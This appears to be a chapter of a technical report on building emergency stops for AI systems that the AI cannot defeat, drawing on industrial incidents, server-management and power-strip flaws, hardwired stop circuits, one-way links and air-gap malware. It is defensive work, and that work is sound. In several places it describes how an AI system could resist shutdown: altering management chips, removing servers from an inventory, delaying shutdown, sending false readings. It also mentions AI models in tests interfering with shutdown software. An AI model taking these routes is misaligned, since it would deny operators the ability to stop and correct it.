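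Repairs are slow because the equipment lasts so long. To update a receiver, a technician typically has to climb to the top of the machine, open the housing and attach a cable. One factory crane the researchers found was installed in 1997 with a wired control. Its owner replaced the control with a radio remote in 2012, and nobody had changed it since. The remote exposed the crane's stop to anyone within radio range. Trend Micro recommends rolling codes or stronger protection, firmware upgrades, and open, well-known protocols. Some vendors had already issued updates when the study appeared.

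### Blocked stops

#### The safety controllers of a petrochemical plant

Unlike a false trip, which is obvious because the system stops, a blocked stop may remain hidden until an emergency. This nearly happened at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. Intruders used malware known as TRITON to target the plant's safety instrumented system, a set of controllers, separate from the ordinary controls, that shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

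The designers assumed that only trusted engineers could reach the safety controllers. The engineers programmed the controllers from an engineering workstation. CISA's *HatMan*, an analysis of the malware, found that the programming protocol required no authentication or encryption, so anyone who controlled the workstation could reprogram the controllers. The plant's network connections let the intruders move from the office computers to the industrial network and then to the safety system. According to Google Cloud, they were inside the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation.

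The malware gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have prevented it from shutting the plant down. They failed because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The investigation of this shutdown uncovered the intruders. Better-written malware might have left the plant running with a safety system that would not act, and the staff might have discovered this only when they needed the system.

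After the attack in August 2017, the intruders broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded. An AI agent with access to a company's documents could learn as much about the company's emergency stop, including who is on duty and which servers the command passes through.

Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, fixed the flaw in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use. The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks, never connect the engineering workstations to any other network, and send data out through a one-way link. The controllers also have a physical key switch that an intruder can't turn over the network. Both the FBI and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommend an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in the "program" position, and the Canadian agency adds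 that staff should remove the key and lock it away.

#### The management chips of servers

In a data hall, the nearest equivalent to the engineering workstation is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board of almost every server. Engineers use this controller to switch the server on or off, watch its console and update its firmware remotely, even when the server's main software has crashed. A remote emergency stop for the hall would probably send its command to these controllers.

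An attacker who controls a server's management chip can make it ignore a shutdown command or switch the server back on a minute later. The attacker could also cause false trips by turning off healthy servers. Many servers have an internal connection between the chip and the main processor, so an AI system that gained administrator rights on its own server might be able to change the chip's settings without crossing any network. In tests, some AI models have interfered with software meant to shut them down.

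In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in the management chips of eight vendors, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. Some of the affected devices control a million dollars' worth of AI hardware and have a web login that requires no password. The new flaws raised the share of chips on companies' internal networks that an intruder could get into without cracking a password from about 12% to roughly one in three. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that the scans included 120,000 internal devices. These internal figures matter more for the data hall than the number of chips exposed to the internet, because the AI system is already inside the building.

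Old flaws also remain unfixed. *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*, in Express Computer, reports that researchers at the security firm Lava found nearly 37,000 servers whose management chips were reachable from the internet. About two-thirds of them gave out data derived from a password without requiring a login, a weakness that has been public since 2013. More than 30% of the passwords behind the captured data were easy to recover. The article also warns that companies that rent AI hardware may share a management network with the provider's other customers. An intruder who compromised one chip could then reach another company's servers, and perhaps its emergency stop.

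Attackers have already used such flaws. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities when it has evidence of actual attacks. In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management-chip software, that lets an attacker bypass the login. Eclypsium, the firm that discovered the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first management-chip flaw in the catalogue. In April 2026, NCSC Ireland warned of a flaw in Cisco's management controller that lets an attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's. That flaw was not in the catalogue at the time.

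#### Networked power strips

If the management chips don't carry out commands, the next option is to cut power to the racks. Many data centres use networked power strips (power distribution units), which let engineers switch outlets on and off remotely. These units are also computers, and CISA's *Dataprobe iBoot-PDU* (2022) warns of flaws in one model that could let an attacker run code on it without logging in. Researchers told The Record that they could find all the cloud-managed units of this model and exploit them through their web interface, even when the units were behind a firewall.

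Other products have had similar problems. SecurityWeek reported nine flaws that the security firm Trellix found in Dataprobe's power strips and CyberPower's software for managing data-centre power. CISA's *Schneider Electric Rack PDU (Update A)* (2021) covers a flaw that could give an attacker elevated access to another brand of strip. These warnings describe researchers' findings, which are weaker evidence than the attacks behind the MegaRAC entry. They do show that cutting electricity does not by itself make a power strip an independent backup, because an intruder may also be able to block its instructions if they arrive over the same network.

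### Stops lost with the network

#### Facebook, October 2021

A remote stop can also fail without an attack. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer issued a command to assess the available capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected every data centre at once. Facebook had a tool to catch such mistakes, but a bug in it let the command through.

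Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. When they withdrew, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp became unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, wrote in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that recovery was slow because both the normal network and the out-of-band path were down, and many of the engineers' internal tools had stopped working without the name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

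A stop that relied on those networks would not have worked for hours, while the servers inside still had power. An AI system on those servers could have kept running and altered or deleted data inside the building. Facebook had rehearsed the loss of whole data centres but never the loss of its backbone, which Janardhan said the company would look for ways to simulate.

#### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, had a similar failure on 8 July 2022. The consultancy Xona Partners reviewed it for the Canadian telecommunications regulator in *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024). During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core of the network. The excess routing information overwhelmed the core routers, and because the mobile and fixed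 networks shared that core, more than 12 million customers lost service.

The management network depended on the same core. Engineers could not reach the routers or their error logs, and took about 14 hours to identify the cause. Many of them also used Rogers phones and had trouble contacting each other, so the company had to send them SIM cards from competitors. Rogers later separated its management network from the core and arranged backup connections through other carriers.

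Both outages were common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. Each company had a nominally separate way to manage its equipment, but it failed along with the main network.

The waterworks has the same weakness at night if the operator on call relies on a mobile phone both to receive alarms and to stop the AI controller from home. An outage like the one at Rogers would cut off both the alarms and the stop while the controller kept setting the chlorine dose. A heartbeat stop would switch the pumps to their fixed dose when the connection failed. This would be a false trip if the controller had been working properly, but the fixed dose is tolerable for a few hours. At the data hall, the same arrangement would disconnect every customer whenever the operators' link broke.

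### The conflict between authentication and availability

The Polish railway and the crane vendors could have prevented most of their false trips with authentication, a check that the command comes from someone with the right to give it. But every check must also work during an emergency. A certificate can expire, an operator may not have their security token with them, and a login server can go down with the rest of the network. An operator who mistypes a password three times under stress may be locked out. If the login sends a code to the operator's phone, the stop also depends on the phone network.

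At Facebook, Janardhan observed that the measures protecting the data centres from intruders had slowed down the engineers trying to repair them during an outage. He thought the tradeoff was worthwhile because the measures improved security every day and such outages should be rare. His reasoning makes sense for routine management but is much weaker for an emergency stop, which exists only for rare events.

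A rough calculation can show which error is more expensive. Strict authentication pays off if

yearly cost of the false trips it prevents > emergencies per year × added chance that the stop fails × cost of a failed stop.

The figures below are invented for the two example sites.

| | Data hall | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| False trips that authentication prevents | One every 2 years | One a year |
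| Cost of a false trip | $5 million | $2,000 |
| Yearly saving | $2.5 million | $2,000 |
| Genuine emergencies | One every 10 years | One every 5 years |
| Added chance that the stop fails | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of a failed stop at which the two sides balance | $1.25 billion | $500,000 |

At the waterworks, a chlorine overdose that made many people ill could easily cost more than $500,000, so the stop should be easy to use even if a prankster occasionally presses it. The choice is harder at the data hall, where strict authentication is better unless a failed stop would cost more than $1.25 billion. Knight Capital's runaway trading cost $460 million, and the theft of a frontier model or an attack on hospitals could cost far more. If poor maintenance raised the 2% figure to 10%, the threshold would fall to $250 million.

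The company can reduce the conflict by treating the stop and the reset differently. A false reset is worse than a false stop because it puts a dangerous system back into operation rather than interrupting the service. The company can therefore reasonably let many people stop the system with little checking, but require strict authentication, perhaps from two people, to restart it. The crane remotes lacked this distinction, and a stranger could send one command as easily as the other. An easy stop still leaves the data hall open to false trips, which would appeal to an extortionist or a competitor.

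Another option is to check the person before the emergency. If the stop is a button in a locked control room, operators prove their identity when they arrive for their shift, and the button needs no password. A remote attacker cannot press it. The site must still ensure that the door opens when the network is down, or it will repeat Facebook's experience on a smaller scale. Some remote stops also avoid part of the conflict through better cryptography, but they have their own dependencies.

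### What a browser-based stop button depends on

Suppose the data hall's engineers put the emergency stop on a web page. The operator logs in and clicks a red button, and a management server tells every management chip to switch off its server. As a backup, it then tells the power strips to cut the outlets. The page might look as simple as a button on the wall, but a typical installation would need all of these devices:

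| Networked device | What the stop needs it for | How it can make the stop fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's computer | Displays the page and sends the click | Malware discards the click or sends a false one |
| Phone for the login code | Confirms the operator's identity | It has no signal or a flat battery |
| Office switch or wireless access point | Connects the control room | A fault cuts the room off |
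| Firewall or remote-access gateway | Admits the operator to the management network | A changed rule blocks the command |
| Routers and the software that configures them | Carry the command across the site | A wrong setting removes every route |
| Name server | Finds the page's address | The page does not load |
| Time server | Keeps logins and certificates valid | A wrong clock makes valid logins fail |
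| Login server | Checks who may press the button | An outage locks everyone out, or an intruder removes the operator's rights |
| Management server | Turns the click into commands | It reports success but sends nothing |
| Inventory database | Lists the servers that run the model | Servers missing from the list keep running |
| Password store | Supplies the logins for chips and strips | A changed password blocks the command |
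| Out-of-band switches | Carry commands to the racks | A fault isolates a whole row |
| Device server | Connects breakers and other equipment that lack a network port | It drops or alters the command |
| Management chip in each server | Switches the server off | It ignores the command or switches the server on again |
| Power strip in each rack | Cuts the outlets | It leaves them on or restores the power |
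| Monitoring server | Shows whether the servers have stopped | It displays "off" while they are running |

Attackers have exploited several kinds of product in this list. In April 2026, CISA added three flaws in Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN Manager, which configures routers across a company's sites, to its catalogue of exploited flaws (Help Net Security, *CISA flags another Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager bug as exploited (CVE-2026-20133)*, 2026). Cisco had confirmed attacks on two of them in March but had not yet flagged the third as exploited. In June, CISA added flaws in UniFi OS, which runs Ubiquiti's network equipment, and in the Lantronix EDS5000, a device server (Security Affairs, *U.S. CISA adds Ubiquiti UniFi OS and Lantronix EDS5000 plugin flaws*). The data hall may use other brands, but the operators would still have to keep every device in the table updated. Updates would not prevent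 every attack, because some flaws come to light only after attackers have used them.

The AI system may also be able to reach these devices more easily than an outsider could. Many companies let agents help run their infrastructure, and such an agent might already have passwords for the management server or the inventory. It could defeat the stop just by removing a few servers from the inventory, because the stop would then miss them and the page would still report that every listed server was off.

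Even without an attacker, the button can fail because it has to shut down every server. Suppose the hall has 250 servers and each management chip independently has a 99.5% chance of carrying out the command. The chance that all of them do is 0.995^250, or about 29%, so at least one server keeps running in the other 71% of cases. A server with eight recent AI chips can have more than a terabyte of fast memory, enough to hold the entire model, so one server left on could be enough to keep the model running.

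The power strips get their commands from the same management server as the other layer, through the same switches, with passwords from the same store, so one changed setting could disable both layers. If the layers were independent and each server's outlet also went off 99.5% of the time, the chance that any server stayed on after both cuts would fall to about 0.6%. That estimate doesn't hold when the layers share these parts.

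A plain contact wired to a breaker between the batteries and the servers works without any of the sixteen devices, as long as the breaker doesn't accept commands from the network.

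## How to build a stop path separate from the AI system's network

A plain contact needs only a few parts, all of which machine builders have used for decades. Most of the work is choosing parts that stop the system when they fail and finding out what the stop path still shares with the AI system.

### The basic circuit

The button has a red head on a yellow background, as required for emergency stops by IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It operates two normally closed contacts, which let current through until someone presses the button. The button's stem forces the contacts apart directly instead of relying on a spring, so a contact that has stuck shut still opens. A mechanical latch then keeps the button down. ISO (2006) made the latch and a manual reset compulsory in the second edition of its emergency-stop standard.

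Each contact has its own loop of wire, or channel, which carries a small current at 24 volts from a monitoring relay in a locked cabinet to the button and back. The relay compares the two channels. While current returns on both, the relay powers the coils of two contactors, which are heavy switches wired one after the other in the supply that the stop has to cut. Each coil is an electromagnet that holds its contactor closed against a spring.

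A stop and a restart then proceed as follows:

1. The operator presses the button, and both channels lose their current.
2. The monitoring relay cuts the current to the contactor coils, usually within a few hundredths of a second.
3. The springs open both contactors. Either one alone would interrupt the supply.
4. When the danger is over, someone twists the button to release the latch. Nothing else changes yet.
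5. Someone presses and releases a separate reset button, which makes the circuit ready again.
6. Someone starts the system with a further, deliberate action.

The diagram in the first edition of the standard, ISO (1996), already showed this order of stop, reset and possible restart. A good relay responds only when the person releases the reset button, so nobody can defeat the manual reset by taping the button down.

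The two channels and the two contactors allow the circuit to survive most single faults and to reveal them:

| Fault | Effect on the stop | How staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks or works loose | The system stops | Immediately |
| The 24-volt supply fails | The system stops | Immediately |
| A crushed cable bypasses one of the button's contacts | The other channel still stops the system | After the next press, the relay will not reset |
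| The two channels touch each other | The system stops, if the relay can detect the contact | Immediately |
| One contactor welds shut | The other still cuts the supply | After the next press, the relay will not reset |
| Someone connects a live wire to both contactor coils | The button has no effect | Only when someone tests the stop or needs it |

The last fault is the most dangerous because it blocks the stop and gives no sign. It is unlikely to happen by accident, but a person with a screwdriver and access to the cabinet could cause it in a minute. The cabinet door therefore needs a lock and an alarm, and the wires to the two coils should take different routes. IEC 60204-1 also requires that a more ordinary fault, a wire touching the equipment's metal frame, neither start the machine unexpectedly nor prevent it from stopping. Builders usually earth one side of the control supply to meet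 this requirement, so that a stray contact blows a fuse and the system stops.

Buttons and contactors have no software to reprogram, but many monitoring relays contain a small processor with a fixed program, and some models have a data port for settings or diagnostics. A site that wants an isolated stop should buy a relay without a data port. ISO (2015), the emergency-stop standard, includes a clause on resetting stops at cableless control stations, so a site that chooses a wired stop is going beyond what the standard requires.

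### What it costs to stop when a wire breaks

Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip, because the system runs only while current flows. In the opposite design, energise-to-trip, pressing the button sends current to a device that opens the breaker. A cut cable or a flat battery disables this kind of stop, and everything looks normal until someone presses the button.

Buyers can end up with an energise-to-trip breaker by accident. The large breakers in data halls often have a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when it receives current. An undervoltage release instead opens the breaker when the release loses voltage. The two accessories look alike on an order form, so the specification should name the undervoltage release.

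With de-energise-to-trip, anyone who cuts the wire stops the system. A builder's drill or a loose terminal can also stop it, and a dip in the supply lasting a fraction of a second can open every breaker. If a false trip costs the data hall $5 million, as assumed earlier, and the circuit fails once in 20 years, false trips cost $250,000 a year on average. Steel conduit for the cable and a battery for the 24-volt supply are worth some of that money. At the waterworks, a broken wire only switches the chlorine pump to its fixed dose, so a false trip does little harm.

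IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, permits energise-to-trip circuits if they continuously check that their wiring is intact, typically with a small test current, and have a dependable power supply. A broken wire then raises an alarm instead of stopping the plant. Designers of fire-suppression systems often choose this arrangement because a false discharge of gas or water is expensive and may be dangerous.

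If the wire in an energise-to-trip circuit breaks, the stop does not work until the wire is repaired, even if an alarm reports the break immediately. This may be acceptable where accidents are the only threat. But someone who wanted to keep a dangerous AI system running could cut the wire shortly before the operators needed it. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, the same cut would shut the system down. Data halls should therefore use de-energise-to-trip circuits, even though these will occasionally cause an expensive false trip.

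### Where to place the cut in the data hall

The data hall's stop has to disconnect the outside links and then cut the power downstream of the batteries. If each of its 250 servers draws 10 kilowatts, the total is 2.5 megawatts, or about 3,600 amperes on a 400-volt three-phase supply. The contactors in an ordinary machine can't switch that much current, so the hall needs several large breakers, each with an undervoltage release. One button circuit can hold them all closed. Each breaker should have an extra contact that lights a lamp on the console when the breaker opens, because a single stuck breaker could leave dozens of servers running.

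The electrician also has to find every other way power reaches a server. Most servers have two power inputs on separate feeds, and the stop must cut both. The battery system normally has a bypass that keeps the hall running during maintenance, so the breakers must come after the point where the bypass rejoins the main supply. Some newer racks contain their own batteries, which would keep the servers running for minutes after every breaker in the building opened. Those racks need another switch between the batteries and the servers.

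Many large breakers can be fitted with a motor that closes them by remote control, or a communication module that accepts commands. Either accessory could undo the stop. The hall should order breakers without them, so that a person has to close each breaker by hand.

The emergency stop must not impair other protections, so fire detection, emergency lighting and door releases need circuits that it doesn't cut. The cooling pumps should also run for a while to carry away the remaining heat, and the log storage needs power throughout. ISO uses the term "span of control" for the equipment that one emergency stop covers, which may be a section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. Every button in the data hall should have the same span, so that an operator in a hurry doesn't have to work out which button covers which row.

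For emergency stops, IEC 60204-1 allows the category 1 stop proposed earlier for the hall and an immediate power cut (category 0). It does not allow category 2, which leaves the power on after the halt. A monitoring relay with a delayed output can time the interval between disconnecting the links and cutting the power. The delay must run out regardless of what the servers do. If the relay waited for a signal that they were ready, the AI system could postpone its own shutdown.

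Cutting the links means stopping the light in the fibres that leave the building. The simplest way is to use a contactor to cut power to the routers at the edge of the site, although routers take several minutes to restart after a false trip. Another option is an optical switch that blocks the fibre when it loses power. Latching versions stay in their last position without power, so they would leave the link connected.

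Listing every link is harder. Besides the main fibres, there may be a line for the out-of-band path, a private connection to another site, and a mobile modem that a contractor installed for repairs and forgot.

### Where to place the cut at the waterworks

At the waterworks, the cut goes between the AI controller and the dosing pumps. Industrial controllers commonly set a pump's rate with a small current, where 4 milliamperes means zero and 20 means full speed. For a chlorine pump that delivers at most 200 grams an hour, the fixed dose of 100 grams corresponds to

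4 + 16 × (100 ÷ 200) = 12 milliamperes.

A changeover relay connects the pump to one of two sources of this current. While the stop circuit has power, the relay's coil holds the contacts towards the AI controller. When the operator presses the button, a spring moves the contacts to a fixed-rate controller. This can be a small box with its own battery and a dial that staff have set to 12 milliamperes. It needs no software, and the operator can turn the dial if the water flow changes.

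Many dosing pumps also accept commands through a data cable. If that cable still runs to the AI controller, the controller may be able to override the dial, so staff should unplug the cable and lock the pump in its analogue mode. The fluoride pump, which can safely stop, gets a contactor in its power supply. A single press then puts the chlorine pump on its fixed dose and switches the fluoride pump off. The changeover should also set off an alarm. Otherwise, if a wire broke at night, the plant could run on the fixed dose for hours without anyone knowing.

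### Independence inside an air gap

IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a failure of the controls cannot compromise it. The two may not share a device if a single fault in that device could both create the danger and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

For example, suppose the waterworks' AI controller and its automatic low-chlorine device share one chlorine analyser. If the analyser sticks at a high value, the controller reduces the dose to correct a nonexistent excess, and the device never detects the resulting shortage. Giving the device its own analyser removes this fault.

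The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies a similar rule to reactors. NRC (2007) explained in a letter that credible failures in other systems, and actions that follow from them, must not prevent safety systems from working. The part about actions is especially relevant to a stop for an AI system, because the system may do things that nobody would call a failure. A designer can apply the rule by checking whether the AI system could affect each part of the stop path, either by breaking down or by acting.

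Congress had written to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about an event at Browns Ferry, a nuclear power plant in Alabama. On 19 August 2006, both pumps that drive water through the core of Unit 3 stopped because their controllers no longer responded. This left the reactor at high power with low water flow, a condition in which it may become unstable. Operators followed their procedures and made an emergency shutdown by hand, from 40% power according to the letter, and all the safety systems worked.

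In its April notice to other plants, NRC (2007) attributed the controllers' failure to excessive traffic on the plant's internal network. Every device on such a network has to read each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, and too many messages can make a device slow or unresponsive. Tests at the plant confirmed that its network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers, even though it ran at only 10 megabits per second. A network of that speed can carry nearly 15,000 of the shortest messages each second.

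This did not require an intruder. The control network was physically and electrically independent of any network that reached outside the plant, but a spokesman for the plant's owner told The Register (2007) that it was connected to "a very large number of controllers and devices" inside. The controller of a water-treatment unit failed at the same moment as the pump controllers. The company never established whether this controller had flooded the network with traffic or had failed because of that traffic. Engineers disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and the plant later added firewalls.

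The air gap around Browns Ferry's network did not protect the devices inside from each other. One faulty breaker module on a command console's private network could likewise cut the console off from all the other modules. An organisation that needs a command console should keep few devices on its network and put a plain button beside the console. The operators at Browns Ferry could still shut down the reactor because the scram did not depend on the failed network.

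### How the operator sees the system

An operator needs information about the AI system, but every cable that brings information to the console is a possible way in. The safest source is a direct instrument, which measures something physical and has no connection to the AI system's computers.

In the data hall, a sensor clamped around each power cable can drive a needle gauge on the console. A reading of zero shows that the power has been cut, even if the management server reports otherwise, though the gauge reveals little about what the model is doing. A passive splitter on each external fibre can divert a little of the outgoing light to a separate traffic counter, so operators can detect an unusual flow of data without relying on the servers that may be sending it.

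The waterworks can use a chlorine analyser with its own display and a flow meter with a dial. Staff can also check the chlorine with a hand kit that turns chlorinated water pink. The test takes a few minutes and works during any network failure.

#### Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost its computer displays because of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm had infected the site's network and produced so much traffic that computers could no longer communicate. The panel that displayed the plant's main safety readings was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes (NRC, 2003).

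The worm did not affect the control and protection functions. Poulsen (2003) reported in *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* that an analogue backup to the safety display also kept working. The backup had no computer for the worm to infect.

The NRC did not consider the event significant, although it acknowledged that the losses had burdened the operators. The reactor contained no fuel that day, and Representative Edward Markey (2003) wrote to the NRC's chairman that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He asked what would have happened at a running plant. Davis-Besse's analogue backup suggests that operators would still have had essential readings, but the incident did not test how well they could have managed an emergency with those alone.

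The worm had entered through a consultant's separate line into the company's network. The line bypassed the company's firewall, which blocked the kind of message the worm used. The NRC had warned plants about such lines in February 2002, but the company's IT staff handled the warning and never passed it on to the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. Those engineers didn't know that the line was a danger or that a software patch had been available for six months.

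Afterwards, the company began to document every external connection. The data hall needs the same kind of list before it can cut its links, and a network diagram is not enough to produce it. Someone should follow the cables through the building with IT and facilities staff.

#### One-way links

Needles and dials cannot display the text an agent is writing or the list of accounts it has opened. To show these, the console needs data from the AI system's own computers. A one-way link can deliver that data without opening a path back to those computers.

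A typical one-way link is a single fibre with a light source but no detector at the sending end, and a detector but no light source at the receiving end. Even an intruder who takes over the computers on both sides cannot send anything backwards over the link, because the hardware cannot transmit in that direction.

Ordinary network software does not work over a one-way link because the receiver normally confirms each portion of a file and requests any that are missing. The link therefore needs an extra computer on each side. The sending computer collects the data in the usual way and transmits it without waiting for confirmation, and the receiving computer reassembles it.

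The sender gets no confirmation that its messages have arrived, so it has to send each one several times. Suppose the AI system's servers send a status message every second, about 31.5 million a year, and the link loses one in a thousand. With single copies, the console would miss about 31,500 messages a year. With three copies, it would miss about one message every 30 years if the losses were independent, but they often aren't, because a loose connector can block all three copies. Sending the copies a few seconds apart helps with short interruptions.

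The console can detect gaps if the messages are numbered, but it cannot request the missing ones. When messages stop, it also cannot distinguish between a broken fibre, a crashed server and an AI system that has switched off its own reporting. The screen should therefore display the age of the latest message and blank out old readings, because outdated readings that show a healthy system are worse than an empty screen. The operator can then check the direct instruments.

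A one-way link also doesn't check whether the data are true, so an AI system that controls the server sending the readings can send false ones through it.

In a press release about Davis-Besse, NRC (2003) stated that a reactor's safety-related systems must be isolated from other systems or have "send-only communication" with them, so that nothing outside can send to them. A receive-only console does take in data from outside, so the computer behind its screen should share nothing with the stop circuit, not even a power supply.

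The servers in the data hall can also send their logs over a one-way link to separate storage, where the AI system can add false entries but cannot delete or alter those already stored. This protects the evidence during the seconds between the loss of the links and the power cut, when the AI system is still running and may have detected that something is wrong.

### A checklist of hidden sharing

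Systems that share no cables can still have common-cause failures, often because they use identical parts. When Duke Power replaced the analogue protection systems at its Oconee nuclear station with digital ones, it had to consider whether a single software fault could disable several redundant units at once. Its *Oconee Nuclear Station Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessment for the RPS/ESPS Digital Upgrade* (2003) examined this problem. Adding more units with the same software would not have removed it.

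A shared dependence on the time is easier to overlook. In February 2007, NRC (2007) warned nuclear plants that that year's change to the dates of daylight saving time in the United States might affect computer-based systems that rely on the time. Such a change applies to every clock on the same day, whether or not a cable connects them.

The following checklist applies to any site that claims to have an isolated stop. Someone who did not design the system should go through it, because designers tend to assume that parts shown separately in their diagrams are also separate in the installed system.

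| Shared item | How it can defeat the stop | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | One failure takes out the console's screen and lamps along with the AI system's servers | Give the console and the stop circuit their own battery |
| Identity service | The server that checks the AI engineers' logins also opens the control-room door | Fit a door lock that works without the network |
| Time source | A wrong clock makes fresh readings look old, or old ones fresh | Give the console its own clock, and keep clocks out of the stop circuit |
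| Building controls | The computer that runs the cooling can also close breakers or unlock cabinets | Remove its access to both |
| Cable routes | A fire or a digger destroys both channels and the cables of the instruments | Run them through different parts of the building |
| Spare parts | Relays from one faulty batch go into both channels | Buy from two makers, or at least from different batches |
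| Maintenance tools | A technician's laptop connects to the AI servers in the morning and the console in the afternoon | Keep a separate laptop that never leaves the control room |
| Maintenance staff | One person makes the same wiring mistake in every cabinet | Have a second person check each one against the drawing |

Sharing is most dangerous where it can keep the AI system running or deceive the operator, as with a building-control computer that can close breakers. It is less dangerous in a de-energise-to-trip circuit, where losing the power supply or both channels stops the system, which is expensive but safe. A small waterworks with only one electrician cannot reasonably hire another just for the dosing pumps, but it can ask a neighbouring plant to inspect the work once a year.

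Some sharing is also useful. If the console's lights go out when the building loses power, the operators know immediately that something is wrong. The site needs a record of each shared item and the reason for accepting it.

### What the SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, attempts to specify isolation for frontier AI. It sets out how an AI company could withstand the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. Engineers from AI companies, security specialists and data-centre operators contributed to the draft, which adds requirements to NIST's catalogue SP 800-53.

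The SL5 network has no connection to any external network, though it may join several sites over encrypted links. It contains smaller isolated networks, called "Weight Enclaves", for the machines with direct access to a model's weights. Each enclave must be in a single building, and hardware must limit how fast data can leave it, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt. The AI chips must be able to block their host servers from reading sensitive memory. Wireless devices are forbidden in the protected areas.

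These rules would make the data hall's stop easier to build. With no outside links, the stop would have fewer connections to cut, and the hardware limit would give operators more time to react. But the hall could not meet the standard while serving customers over the internet. The standard is mainly for companies that use their models internally to automate AI research.

The draft does not address emergency shutoff. Its three physical controls cover unescorted access, double-door entrances and electromagnetic emissions, and it omits PE-10, NIST's control on emergency power shutoff. Thiergart and colleagues may not have meant to reject PE-10, because they cover only measures that take years to prepare and expect a company to also adopt most controls from existing high-security baselines. NIST's baseline for high-impact systems includes PE-10. Still, breakers downstream of the batteries and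 separate cable routes are hard to add to a finished building, so they would fit the draft's criterion.

The draft classes misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat. It considers many of the defences against states useful against these models too, but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions. This may explain why the draft includes no emergency stop, since a company worried mainly about spies needs to protect its secrets more than it needs to switch off its own model. The draft also leaves open how far protected areas at different sites should have separate power, cooling and fire suppression.

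Several SL5 requirements would help protect a stop path. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers where two sites connect, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the link. The two contactors in a stop circuit could likewise come from different suppliers. The draft also requires hardened or alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves a protected area. Running a stop wire through such conduit would make it harder to cut or bridge the wire unnoticed.

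Other requirements could make the stop button harder to wire and reach. A protected area needs shielding against radio signals, and a copper wire through its wall can carry signals out, so the site must filter the wire or put the console inside. If the console is inside, staff outside would have to pass through a double-door entrance to reach the button. Nobody could be inside alone, because the draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times. The control room would therefore need at least two people on every shift, or a button outside the area as well.

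The draft also requires two people to approve sensitive commands, especially those involving the model's weights. NIST's commentary on this control, which the draft reproduces, advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when safety requires an immediate response. Each company decides which commands the rule covers, so a company that adopts the standard should explicitly exclude the emergency stop and keep the rule for the reset.

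## How an isolated console can still be infected or misled

A console with no cable to the AI system still needs spare parts, repairs and perhaps software updates, and people bring all of these in by hand. Its operator also needs information about the AI system, and that information may be false.

The damage an infection can do depends on how much the console computes. A plain contact has no software for malware to change. On a receive-only console, malware can falsify the screen but cannot block the button. On a command console, malware can discard the operator's command and report that the AI system has stopped. A simpler console is therefore safer from infection, but it does not better protect the operator from false information.

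### Removable media and maintenance laptops

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known malware toolkits built to cross air gaps. All ran on Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Attackers used all of them for espionage, and at least one, Stuxnet, also sabotaged equipment. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, a feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. ESET's Alexis Dorais-Joncas says in Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* that USB drives are the only observed way into air-gapped networks.

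The true number of toolkits is probably higher, because security companies discover much malware through reports that their products send back, and isolated computers send none. The oldest known sample, from a tool called USBStealer, dates from 2005, but according to SecurityWeek nobody described the tool publicly until 2014.

In October 2024, ESET described a group called GoldenJackal that had built two separate toolkits for isolated computers. The group used the first at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and the second against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. The embassy attack worked roughly like this:

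1. Someone plugs a USB drive into an infected computer that has internet access. Malware copies itself to the drive, probably disguised as a folder.
2. Someone plugs the drive into the isolated computer and opens the false folder. The malware installs itself and saves details of the computer on the drive.
3. The drive returns to the connected computer, which sends the details to the attackers and receives programs in reply.
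4. The drive goes back to the isolated computer, and the malware there runs the new programs without anyone clicking on anything.

ESET never recovered the component that performs the first step and inferred its behaviour from a later tool. It also couldn't find out how the group first entered the networks.

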